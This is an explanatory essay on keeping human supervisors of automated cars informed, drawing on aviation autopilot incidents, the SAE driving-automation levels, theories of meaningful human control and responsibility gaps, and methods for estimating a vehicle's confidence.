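# Keeping the human supervisor of an automated driving system informed: machine confidence, explanation and responsibility

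## Why the supervisor cannot tell what is going on

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task of driving for sustained periods, usually only on certain roads and in certain conditions. Simpler systems steer and control the speed but leave the driver to watch the road. All but the most capable systems depend on a person, the supervisor, who either watches the automation and steps in when it goes wrong or takes over when it signals that it cannot continue. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have warned since the early 1980s that people do this job badly. One reason is that they often have little idea how well the machine is performing. Designers can try to fix this by using displays, sounds or speech to give the supervisor state information, which covers what mode the system is in, what it detects, what it will do next and how well it is performing.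 Two further questions are whether people supervise any better with this information and whether having it makes it fair to blame them when they don't.

Much of the thinking comes from aviation, where crews had to live with autopilots long before drivers did.

### Two autopilots and a control wheel

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that the problem with automation was that it gave too little feedback to the people in charge of it. He disagreed with the many writers who, by the late 1980s, blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation". His evidence came mainly from aviation incidents.

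In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power from its outer right engine. The loss would normally have swung the plane to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it could correct no further. The plane then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

US accident investigators give a fuller account than Norman's in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The crew knew about the engine, because the flight engineer saw that it was not responding and told the captain that it had flamed out. But they missed what the control wheel was doing. The autopilot could roll the aircraft but could not move the rudder, so as the thrust grew more lopsided it turned the wheel further to the left, eventually by about 23 degrees. The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds while he worried about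 the falling airspeed. At first the attitude indicator, which displays bank, read level or nearly level, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. The investigators concluded that, apart from the airspeed, only the wheel would have shown that control was being lost, and the captain did not include the wheel in his regular scan. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, to push the nose down faster by hand, the plane had rolled past 45 degrees.

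The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. Norman blamed the design. Some evidence supports the NTSB. Other crews had coped with similar trouble from the same engine on two earlier flights, and for about the last twenty seconds the attitude indicator showed a serious bank, right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching. But before that, safety depended on a pilot checking the position of a wheel he was not holding, and the NTSB itself wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, which is Norman's complaint too.

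Norman's other autopilot case, from a voluntary report to NASA's aviation safety system in 1987, ended better. Shortly after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the gauge for tank 3 was dropping, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. When he mentioned it, the captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, leaving the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level.

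In both cases the information was available in the cockpit. This kind of autopilot moves the same wheel that the pilots use, so anyone could have seen it turn. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA 727 simulator. The second officer had read the incident report and still did not notice the wheel. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that a cue can be available without being noticeable.

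### The first officer who remarks on it

Norman then imagines a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain the two cases look much alike, since something or somebody else is now flying. Suppose an engine slowly loses power. The autopilot compensates, and the crew finds out by luck. Norman expects the first officer would soon remark "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and wonder aloud why. He would not need to know the cause for the remark to be useful. In the real fuel leak, the second officer could not explain his gauge reading either, but his comment was enough to start the captain looking.

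Norman concludes from this that the fault lies in the absence of continual feedback and interaction, not in automation itself. He supports this with a third case, which involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no answer. The silence did not worry him because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. The captain was probably incapacitated, perhaps already dead. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation, a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground", and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

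The Cape Cod crash shows that people can fall out of touch without any machine coming between them. It also weakens the picture of the talkative first officer, since this human partner gave no feedback. The 747 case is awkward for Norman too, because its first officer did speak up, about the airspeed and then about the bank, but the second remark came too late to help. The argument therefore depends on a crew that habitually comments early, on effort as well as on results, and Norman says he has experienced, well-socialised crews in mind. He also planned a formal experiment to test the comparison.

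Norman argues that designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. Feedback matters only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen, and the human is there to deal with those events.

Norman wanted feedback closer to the running talk of colleagues, informative without being intrusive, but admitted, "We do not yet know how to do this with automatic devices." He gave alarms as a bad example, because each instrument sounds a buzzer when a reading crosses a single threshold, and the buzzers multiply until they become a problem themselves. Attempts at something better tended either to convey too little or to nag like a back-seat driver. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual wheel movement, but the next fault would involve a different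 system and a slightly different anomaly. To catch faults in general, a machine would have to monitor its own monitoring. Norman thought existing automation had the worst level of intelligence, enough to take over from people but not enough to handle every abnormality or keep them informed. He thought it should become either less intelligent or more so. When he put the published version, *Problem of Automation* (1990), on his website some fifteen years later, he added that it was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars. Driving researchers have since tested regular feedback.

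### Bainbridge's ironies

Feedback would help only supervisors who could use it, and there was already reason to doubt that they could. Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries in *Ironies of Automation*. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet they leave him every task they could not work out how to automate. His remaining job is therefore an arbitrary collection of the hard parts.

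Part of that job is taking over. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a process becomes a beginner again, and he gets the controls back when something is wrong and he needs to be better than average. He also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that hands-on work gives. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that feel, but a person who must act at once doesn't have that time.

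Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure does not apply directly to driving, where the view ahead changes constantly, but the driver is likewise watching for a rare event, a mistake by a system that is usually right. Monitoring is also difficult for a logical reason. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can hardly check its decisions as it makes them.

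Bainbridge had also seen Norman's problem six years before him. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that no trend appears until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movement, and that they "should fail obviously". People admire graceful degradation, the ability to get gradually worse instead of collapsing, but she thought it was a defect in a machine supervised by a human because it hides the failure.

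Bainbridge differs from Norman on how much feedback can achieve. A well-informed operator may still be out of practice, and operators get less practice as systems become more reliable. Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her term to the discipline itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation. Such solutions, including new displays, can add to the problem.

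### What each level of driving automation asks of the human

For cars, people usually describe the human's job using the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an engineering association, wrote this edition jointly with the standards body ISO. By October 2025, ISO listed its own version, published under the same title in 2021, as due for revision.

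| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving, watch the system and correct it |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system throughout, and correct it without waiting for an alert |
| 3 | Drives, within set conditions | Stay ready to take over on request, or when the vehicle has an evident fault |
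| 4 | Drives and handles its own failures, within set conditions | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing while the system is on |

The most important change for the supervisor comes between levels 2 and 3. In SAE's plain-language chart for the public (SAE, 2021), users of level 2 features "must constantly supervise", while at level 3 "when the feature requests, you must drive". At level 3, SAE International expects what it calls receptivity, which it compares to hearing a fire alarm or a telephone, because people can respond to either without watching it. A level 3 user is expected to notice a tyre blowing out even without an alert, because the car pulls to one side, but not to notice the glass falling out of a side mirror.

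Strictly speaking, only people at levels 1 and 2 "supervise", and only levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). Researchers use both terms more loosely, and many papers use "ADS" for level 2 systems. The difference matters when interpreting their results, because a display that helps someone who is already watching the road may do nothing for someone who is reading.

One of SAE International's examples closely resembles the fuel leak. A level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured, and keeps going by using other information, such as a digital map or the position of the vehicle ahead. The lines return, but a little later they disappear for longer, and the system issues a takeover request, an alert that the human must resume driving. The system has behaved correctly, as SAE International says, but the drive has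 felt ordinary to the user, who learns of the difficulty only when the system can no longer manage it.

J3016 is a taxonomy and imposes no requirements on manufacturers. It assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of what the person is doing, so a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". The level 3 definition itself calls for only one message, the takeover request, so any wider duty to keep the user informed has to come from another source.

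### Knowing the system and knowing the moment

Human-factors researchers distinguish a person's general understanding of a machine from what that person knows about it at a given moment. The general understanding is called a mental model, and it covers what the system can do and how it responds. Norman points out that users build this model entirely from what the equipment, its surroundings and its instructions present to them, which he calls the system image. He adds that once users have issued a command, feedback is their only means of updating the model. The NTSB thought the 747 captain should have known that his autopilot could not use the rudder. A pilot who knows this has a reason to look at the wheel when an engine fails.

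Knowledge of the moment is called situation awareness. In the most widely used account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. The second officer with the odd gauge had reached only the first. He saw the reading fall, but did not understand what it meant and could not have predicted where it would lead. Critics complain that the idea invites circular reasoning, in which an investigator infers lost awareness from a bad response and then uses the lost awareness to explain that response. This is a fair criticism of accident reports, but a weaker one of studies that measure what people know separately from how they perform.

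Mode confusion is a failure of both kinds of knowledge. The person believes the system is in one mode, or state of operation, when it is in another, and so expects it to do things it will not do. This can happen in cars because the SAE level depends on which feature is on, and a single car may have features at several levels. SAE International describes a level 1 steering feature that loses a camera and switches itself off as it displays a malfunction message in the centre console. The driver has to steer from that moment, but a driver who is not looking at the console will go on thinking that the car is steering, and so will be wrong about both the machine's job and their own.

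The supervisor needs this knowledge to rely on the system appropriately, leaving it alone when it is right and intervening when it is wrong. Supervisors can trust a system too much or too little. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, puts complacency at one end and resistance to the technology at the other, and argues that well-calibrated trust must change with the situation. A driver who fairly judges from the car's overall record that it can be trusted 95 per cent of the time still does not know which minutes make up the other 5 per cent. Endsley also restates Bainbridge's last irony as a conundrum: the more automation designers add and the more reliable they make it, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

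### Five questions for a display

"What is going on?" is too broad for a designer to answer, but it can be split into five narrower questions: what is the system doing, why, what will it do next, how sure is it, and what must I do now? The first three are usually credited to Earl Wiener, who reported that airline pilots kept asking them in the newly computerised cockpits of the 1980s. Endsley makes the same three into interface requirements, which she calls understandability, transparency and predictability. She also asks designers to show the system's confidence level and to support people through changes of mode, which covers the last two questions.

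The car with the missing lane lines is steering by the vehicle ahead because it can no longer detect the lines. It will carry on for a short stretch, then request a takeover if the lines stay hidden. The question "How sure is it?" calls for an estimate rather than a fact, and Endsley divides it into four: whether the system is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions its designers planned for, and whether its actions will meet the user's goals. Here the answer would be "less sure than a minute ago", which is close to what Norman's imaginary first officer volunteers. What the user needs to do depends on the level of automation. At level 3, the user should be ready but need do nothing yet. At level 2, the driver should have been watching all along and may need to take the wheel now.

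These questions also relate to the levels of situation awareness. Showing the system's current behaviour supports perception, giving its reasons supports understanding, and showing its intentions supports projection. Its confidence can help the supervisor judge how closely to watch. A takeover request alone conveys only what to do, so a person who has just looked up from a book must work out the rest in a few seconds.

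But all five answers come from the machine whose performance is in doubt. During a silent failure, which the system does not detect or signal, the display may continue to show that all is well. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself is not working. In a car, the driver has to notice, relying on the view through the windscreen and any prior knowledge of where such systems tend to fail.

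## What a supervisor must know to be fairly held responsible

When a system fails without warning and the driver doesn't notice, the car may hit something. At level 2, the obvious person to blame is the driver, whose job was to watch. Whether that is fair depends on what the driver knew and could have done. Philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands worked on this problem together from 2017 to 2021, under the heading of meaningful human control.

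### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments had promised to keep a human "in the loop" whenever such weapons used lethal force. Critics replied that a person in the loop could approve whatever the machine proposed without controlling anything. The debate led to the demand that operators make informed, conscious decisions, which *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* applies to cars. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a fuller theory of meaningful human control in 2018, and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, worked out what it means for driving. In their view, control requires two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, but does not require anyone's hands on the wheel.

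Tracking requires the behaviour of the whole system (car, driver, manufacturer and traffic rules) to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver hurrying home who would like to ignore a stop sign. The car should stop anyway, because other people's reasons count too. The theory leaves it to society to decide whose reasons should take priority in general.

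*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the most exact statement of tracing, the condition that concerns people. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, be aware that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

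This definition does not mention displays, but a driver would probably need one to satisfy it. A level 2 driver's role is to step in when the system goes wrong. A general understanding of the system is not enough for that, because the driver must also be able to tell when the moment has come. Tracing depends on what the driver understands rather than on what the car has transmitted, so the information must also be understandable, which a fault code would not be.

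Tracing requires at least one person, but not necessarily the driver. An engineer who knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for them could satisfy it even if the driver knows almost nothing. So the theory does not strictly require every driver to be well informed. It does support the claim that if the law or the manufacturer intends to hold the driver responsible for catching mistakes, the driver needs the information needed to catch them.

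Calvert and his co-authors divide the knowledge a supervisor needs into "know-that", an understanding of how the system works, and "know-how", the ability to use it properly. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are an extreme example of missing know-that. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) recounts that the pilots did not know that the automatic control system that contributed to the accidents was installed. Car buyers know that they have bought an assistance system, but may not know much more about it. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told the Delft group that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand these features.

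### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues applied both conditions to three crashes. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit a lorry trailer that its sensors had not detected. In Arizona in 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a pedestrian while its operator was distracted. In California that year, another Tesla on Autopilot ran into a parked police car. All three cars failed the tracking condition, because anyone concerned would have wanted the car to brake or swerve.

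Tracing gave a less clear result. Tesla had told its drivers to pay continual and full attention, and Uber had told its drivers to stay attentive and intervene if the system failed. The drivers could therefore have known that they might have to answer for a crash. But Calvert and his co-authors doubt that the drivers could understand either the system's capabilities or their own ability to react, because research on monitoring suggests that people cannot do the job as the companies described it.

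Part of this argument is weak because it treats the fact that none of the drivers took suitable evasive action as evidence that they lacked the capacity to monitor. Critics find the same circular reasoning in accident reports about situation awareness. A capable driver who chose to look at a phone would have left the same evidence. The general research on monitoring is stronger evidence, although it cannot show what any one of these drivers was capable of.

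The Uber crash is the most instructive case about what a supervisor needs to be told. The software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact, and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed to brake. Uber had disabled the emergency braking manoeuvre and had not designed the system to alert the operator that braking was needed. Only the operator could still act, but she had no warning and was not watching the road. An alert at 1.3 seconds might have come too late, since Calvert, Johnsen and George cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. Some sign of an unidentified object at six seconds would have given her a better chance. She would still bear some blame for not watching, but a company has a weak case for putting all the blame on an operator when it did not design the system to warn her.

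### Four gaps in responsibility

The Delft theory was meant to close "responsibility gaps", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. People are to blame for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. If nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do, nobody is to blame when it does harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, and that systems that don't learn can create them too.

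The gap Matthias described is the *culpability gap*. It arises, for example, when a driver, a carmaker, a software supplier and a licensing agency all contribute to an avoidable crash, but each has a legitimate excuse because none could have predicted or prevented it alone.

The *moral accountability gap* concerns explaining oneself, which people often have to do even when nobody is accusing them of anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because software produced it. A driver whose passenger asks why the car has just braked may be in the same position. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term *public accountability gap* when a public official cannot explain themselves to citizens or a court.

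The last is the *active responsibility gap*, which concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Those who design, control or use a system may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or may know of it but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, one driver may believe that the system is in charge and that watching is optional. Another may know that she must watch, but have stopped doing so after forty minutes of uneventful motorway. A clear statement of the driver's role may help the first driver, but will do little for the second.

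Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI, meaning systems whose users can study how inputs lead to outputs, is not enough to close all four responsibility gaps. They call the temptation to think it is "technical solutionism". Some explanations are available only after the event, and only to a few specialists with plenty of time, so nobody can use them to prevent it. Explaining the algorithm also doesn't settle which of the many people and organisations involved should have done what.

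More surprisingly, they think that explainability is not always necessary either. Suppose that a manager puts a car on the public road knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain its behaviour. If the car kills someone, the manager is culpable and cannot use its opacity as an excuse, having known about it from the start. The same reasoning extends, with some care, to drivers. A driver who has learned that the car often fails to see stationary vehicles, and who looks away while approaching a queue, cannot plead ignorance of how the vision software works. Knowing where a system fails can matter more for blame than knowing why. However, the driver had less choice than the manager about how the car was built, and can be fairly blamed only if the warning came in a form that an ordinary person could use.

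### Are the gaps new, or real?

Some philosophers think this problem is much smaller than it appears. The deflationary view that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take most seriously comes from a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller. Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the people involved took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat intelligent machines the same way. In their view, if a machine reduces overall risk, keeps the risk to each individual low and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible, some accidents will be nobody's fault, and this is not a moral problem.

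Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable and that culpability gaps are not new, because large bureaucracies and companies have always been able to do harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. But they object that Simpson and Müller assume what needs to be shown. Engineers and courts have long experience of what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but not yet for a machine whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users at once. Leaving technical experts to set the threshold for reasonable care would also let the profession decide when its own members are blameless.

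More of the argument is now about the concept of a responsibility gap itself. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This division suits the supervisor's case fairly well, because not knowing that the car is in trouble and being unable to do anything about it are different problems with different remedies.

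The deflationists seem to have the stronger case on the narrow question of culpability. It is hard to find a car crash that is blameless in a way that no bridge collapse could be. But their reply does not address active responsibility. Even if every past crash could be classified as somebody's fault or nobody's, a driver who does not understand the job would still be doing it badly today. An automated car also differs from a bridge in having a person on board whose official role is to notice when it is about to fail.

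### The moral crumple zone

When an automated driving system has a human supervisor, that person may receive too much blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human takes the blame that might otherwise reach the technology and its makers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a driver in this position as someone whom others blame, and may hold legally liable, for something the driver could not control.

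From the outside, a crumple zone can look like a closed responsibility gap, because the law holds an inattentive driver liable and the case ends there. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a Delft workshop where experts made much the same point by distinguishing nominal liability from real responsibility. The eleven participants, from universities, industry and government, agreed that drivers' control at levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, and that some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. This is informed opinion, not measurement. The paper also says that level 3 drivers must remain vigilant throughout, which is more than SAE's definition requires. But the participants' main worry about level 3, that people will not be ready when they have to take over, still applies under SAE's definition.

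Information about the system's state can keep drivers out of the moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little control over, but it can also make that blame more likely. Suppose a car displays a small amber symbol one second before it leaves the lane. The data log will record a warning, which makes the driver easier to blame even though the symbol did not make the crash easier to avoid. To be fair to the driver, a designer must therefore check whether someone who receives each message can still do something useful in response.

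### Scoring who understands the system

Tracing is difficult to apply as it stands because people understand systems to different degrees. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, accepts that the philosophical concept gives too little practical guidance and that rival interpretations have been diverging. One of the Delft group's attempts to make the concept usable is the evaluation cascade, a scoring procedure from 2019, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe as follows.

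Assessors list the people who might be in control and score each of them from 0 to 5 on four aspects: (A) whether they exert operational control, (B) how far a human is involved, (C) their ability to understand and use the system, and (D) their ability to understand their moral responsibility for it. For each aspect, the assessors keep only the highest score anyone received. They then work from A to D, at each step taking the lower of that aspect's highest score and the previous step's result. The result at D is the score for the whole system.

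Here is the procedure with invented scores for a level 2 car, its driver and the engineer who designed the automation.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and using the system | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Understanding moral responsibility | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

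The car scores 3 out of 5. The driver scores only 2 on aspect C, but the engineer's 5 replaces that score. Aspect C receives 4 rather than 5 only because the score of 4 on aspect B limits it.

The group uses the highest score because control may already be guaranteed if one person performs an aspect perfectly. This fits the theory, which requires at least one suitable person, and the engineer does combine a 5 for understanding with a 3 for moral awareness. The final 3 is therefore defensible as a statement that somebody can answer for how the car behaves, but it doesn't show whether the driver can. The driver doesn't understand the car, and the engineer who does is not in it. If one person had to meet all four aspects, each person would be rated by their lowest score, which is 2 for the driver and 1 for the engineer, and the car would get a 2.

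A worse consequence for display designers is that the cascade in this example cannot detect a change in the driver's understanding, which is what state information is meant to produce. The car still scores 3 whether a new interface raises the driver's understanding from 2 to 5 or the manufacturer removes the interface and the driver's understanding falls to nothing.

The procedure can still expose problems when nobody scores well. In the Delft group's worked example, a car that could be driven manually or automatically scored 5 and 4 on the first two aspects but only 2 on both understanding of the system and understanding of moral responsibility, so its overall score was 2. Applying the cascade to a supervisor's situation would require reporting each person's scores separately, not only the highest scorer's. The scores are also subjective judgements, so it makes sense to ask drivers as well,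 as *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) does, and to test them in simulators.

### Measuring the human's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) tried to avoid subjective scores by measuring how much the human affects what happens. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties assigned to the operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to outcomes. An operator can have a great deal of role responsibility and almost no causal responsibility, as in the crumple zone.

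Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An evenly split yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Write Z for the action that the human and the machine together end up taking, and Y for everything on the machine's side, including its sensor readings, its analysis and its preferred action. Then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

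The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything the machine contributed is known. The model allows for no other source of variation, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The ratio runs from 0, when the machine fully determines the action, to 1, when the machine has no effect on it.

Suppose that a machine makes yes-or-no decisions that split evenly, and a supervisor overrides 5 per cent of them at random. The final decisions still split evenly, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the machine's choice will predict the final decision correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

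−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29

The supervisor therefore gets a causal responsibility score of about 0.29 for interfering blindly. Suppose the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, in a way that its own data doesn't reveal. A second supervisor, who catches every error and never intervenes otherwise, also scores 0.29. A third, who ignores the machine and tosses a coin, scores 1, the maximum. A fourth, who reverses every decision, scores 0, because the outcome is then entirely predictable from the machine's choice.

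The formula is meant to measure contribution, not quality, so none of this is a mistake in it. But it limits how far the score can be used to judge blame. If the car makes no errors for an hour, a driver who watches attentively and a driver who sleeps both score 0.

State information has a similar limitation. If a driver brakes whenever the display shows low confidence, and never otherwise, the driver's share of causal responsibility is 0, even if this habit prevents several crashes, because the display is part of the machine's contribution. Douer and Meyer conclude that humans have significant causal responsibility only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement in choosing what to do. For a driver, that source is the view through the windscreen. This suggests that a good display should help drivers compare the machine's picture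 of the road with their own, rather than only signal when to act.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system in which an operator and a machine both try to tell targets from non-targets. They assumed that the operator knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of the available information. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, and when it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. These results assume that the operator and the machine's designers agreed on how much each kind of mistake mattered. When their priorities differed sharply, even an operator much weaker than the machine deferred to it less and had a share of 40 to 50 per cent.

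Because the measure assumes an ideal operator, it is best used to judge how much an attentive, well-informed person could have contributed in the driver's seat. If the answer is almost nothing, it is unfair to treat the actual driver as the main safeguard, however inattentive they were. If the answer is a lot, the driver can't be excused on the grounds that nobody could have helped, though the measure still does not show that this particular driver is to blame.

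Even this would take considerable work for cars. The model ignores time and assumes that people and machines behave consistently, but drivers learn, get tired and sometimes have two seconds to respond. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) later applied the model, also as a proof of concept, and left more complex automation for future work.

### What each supervisor needs to know

Neither score can replace asking what a particular person needs to know to do a particular job. Combining the tracing condition with the roles SAE assigns gives two rather different lists of what people need to know. Manufacturers and sellers can provide the first items on each list before the drive, but the car has to provide the rest.

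A level 2 driver needs to be told:

- that they are responsible for the driving throughout, and that the system may fail without any alert
- where this system tends to fail, in terms of things a driver can see, such as faded lane lines or stationary vehicles
- which features are on at this moment, and so which parts of the driving the car is not doing
- what the system has detected, so that the driver can notice what it has missed
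- what it is about to do, early enough to stop it
- when it is coping less well than usual, while there is still time to act
- that a feature has switched itself off, in a way that reaches someone who is looking at the road.

A level 3 user needs to be told:

- that they may stop watching the road but must remain able to respond, which rules out sleeping
- that they must also respond to an evident fault in the vehicle, even if no request comes
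- how much time a takeover request normally leaves, so that they can judge what else it is safe to do
- that the car really is in level 3 and not in a level 2 mode that feels the same
- when the system expects to reach the end of the conditions it can handle, and whether a takeover is becoming more likely
- when a request comes, that they must drive, how long they have, why the system is giving up and where the danger is
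- when the handover is complete, so that nobody is left assuming that the car is still driving.

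## Producing a confidence signal worth showing

Supervisors at both levels need to know when the car is performing worse than usual, and a display can show this only if the car can estimate it. Confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to perceive or handle a situation correctly. Engineers can produce this estimate in several ways, but none detects every kind of problem.

### Where the estimate comes from

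The easiest confidence signal to obtain comes from the perception software. A neural network that labels objects gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. A score of 0.97 for "car" is usually not a reliable estimate of the probability that the object is a car, because training pushes the network to put as much of its score as possible on the correct label. This drives scores towards 1 even when the evidence is weak.

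These scores are also a poor guide to unfamiliar input. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested how well various measures separate ordinary camera images from darkened, blurred or otherwise altered ones. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best measure taken from the model's own predictions averaged 0.543, while a separate anomaly score for the images reached 0.830.

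Engineers can also run several models on the same scene and measure how much their answers differ. A method called dropout takes less computing: it runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Disagreement can reveal a scene that the training data covered thinly, but models trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong answer. Dropout was one of the measures that did little better than guessing on the altered images.

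Sensor quality is easier to explain to a driver. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in simulation. In direct sunlight or heavy rain, its perception software became highly uncertain about lane boundaries and vehicles ahead. A monitor that checks for glare or water on the lens would catch such cases, but it would miss the problem when the image is clear and shows something that was not in the software's training data, such as a bicycle strapped to the roof of a car.

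Another approach ignores the software's inner workings and asks how close the car is to the limits of its operating domain, the conditions its designers intended it for. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, built such a system for a level 2 Volvo. They gave each road condition a coefficient between 0 and 1, using engineering judgement and recorded driving, and multiplied the coefficients together:

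Score = 5 × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A straight rural road in clear weather with good markings scores 5. Roadworks have a coefficient of 0.75 and light rain 0.83, so together they lower the score to about 3.1. That is below 3.76, the middle of the three thresholds, so the system would treat automation as unavailable. A roundabout has a coefficient of 0, so its score is 0 in any conditions.

The useful output is a countdown. The system finds the next place on the route where the score will cross the threshold and converts the distance into time. In 70 hours of driving on public roads, most countdowns were within 20 seconds of the actual time when first calculated, and the car updated them as it got closer. The first notice came 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation, and drivers typically switched to manual with 20 to 25 seconds left. However, all seven drivers worked for the companies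 involved, and the team had repeatedly corrected its map data for the route. De Campos and colleagues don't claim that the countdowns would be as accurate on other roads. The score also predicts only whether the assistance will be available, not how well it will drive, so it wouldn't change if a child ran into a dry, well-marked road.

The remaining approach is to learn from past failures. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving model on video from Swiss roads and counted a failure whenever its speed or steering angle differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. They then trained a second network to predict failures over the next two seconds, using separate recordings because a driving model performs too well on its own training data to reveal its weaknesses. The second network outperformed dropout, but the labels were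 imperfect. Many "failures" occurred at intersections, partly because the driving model had no route and could not tell which way the driver meant to go.

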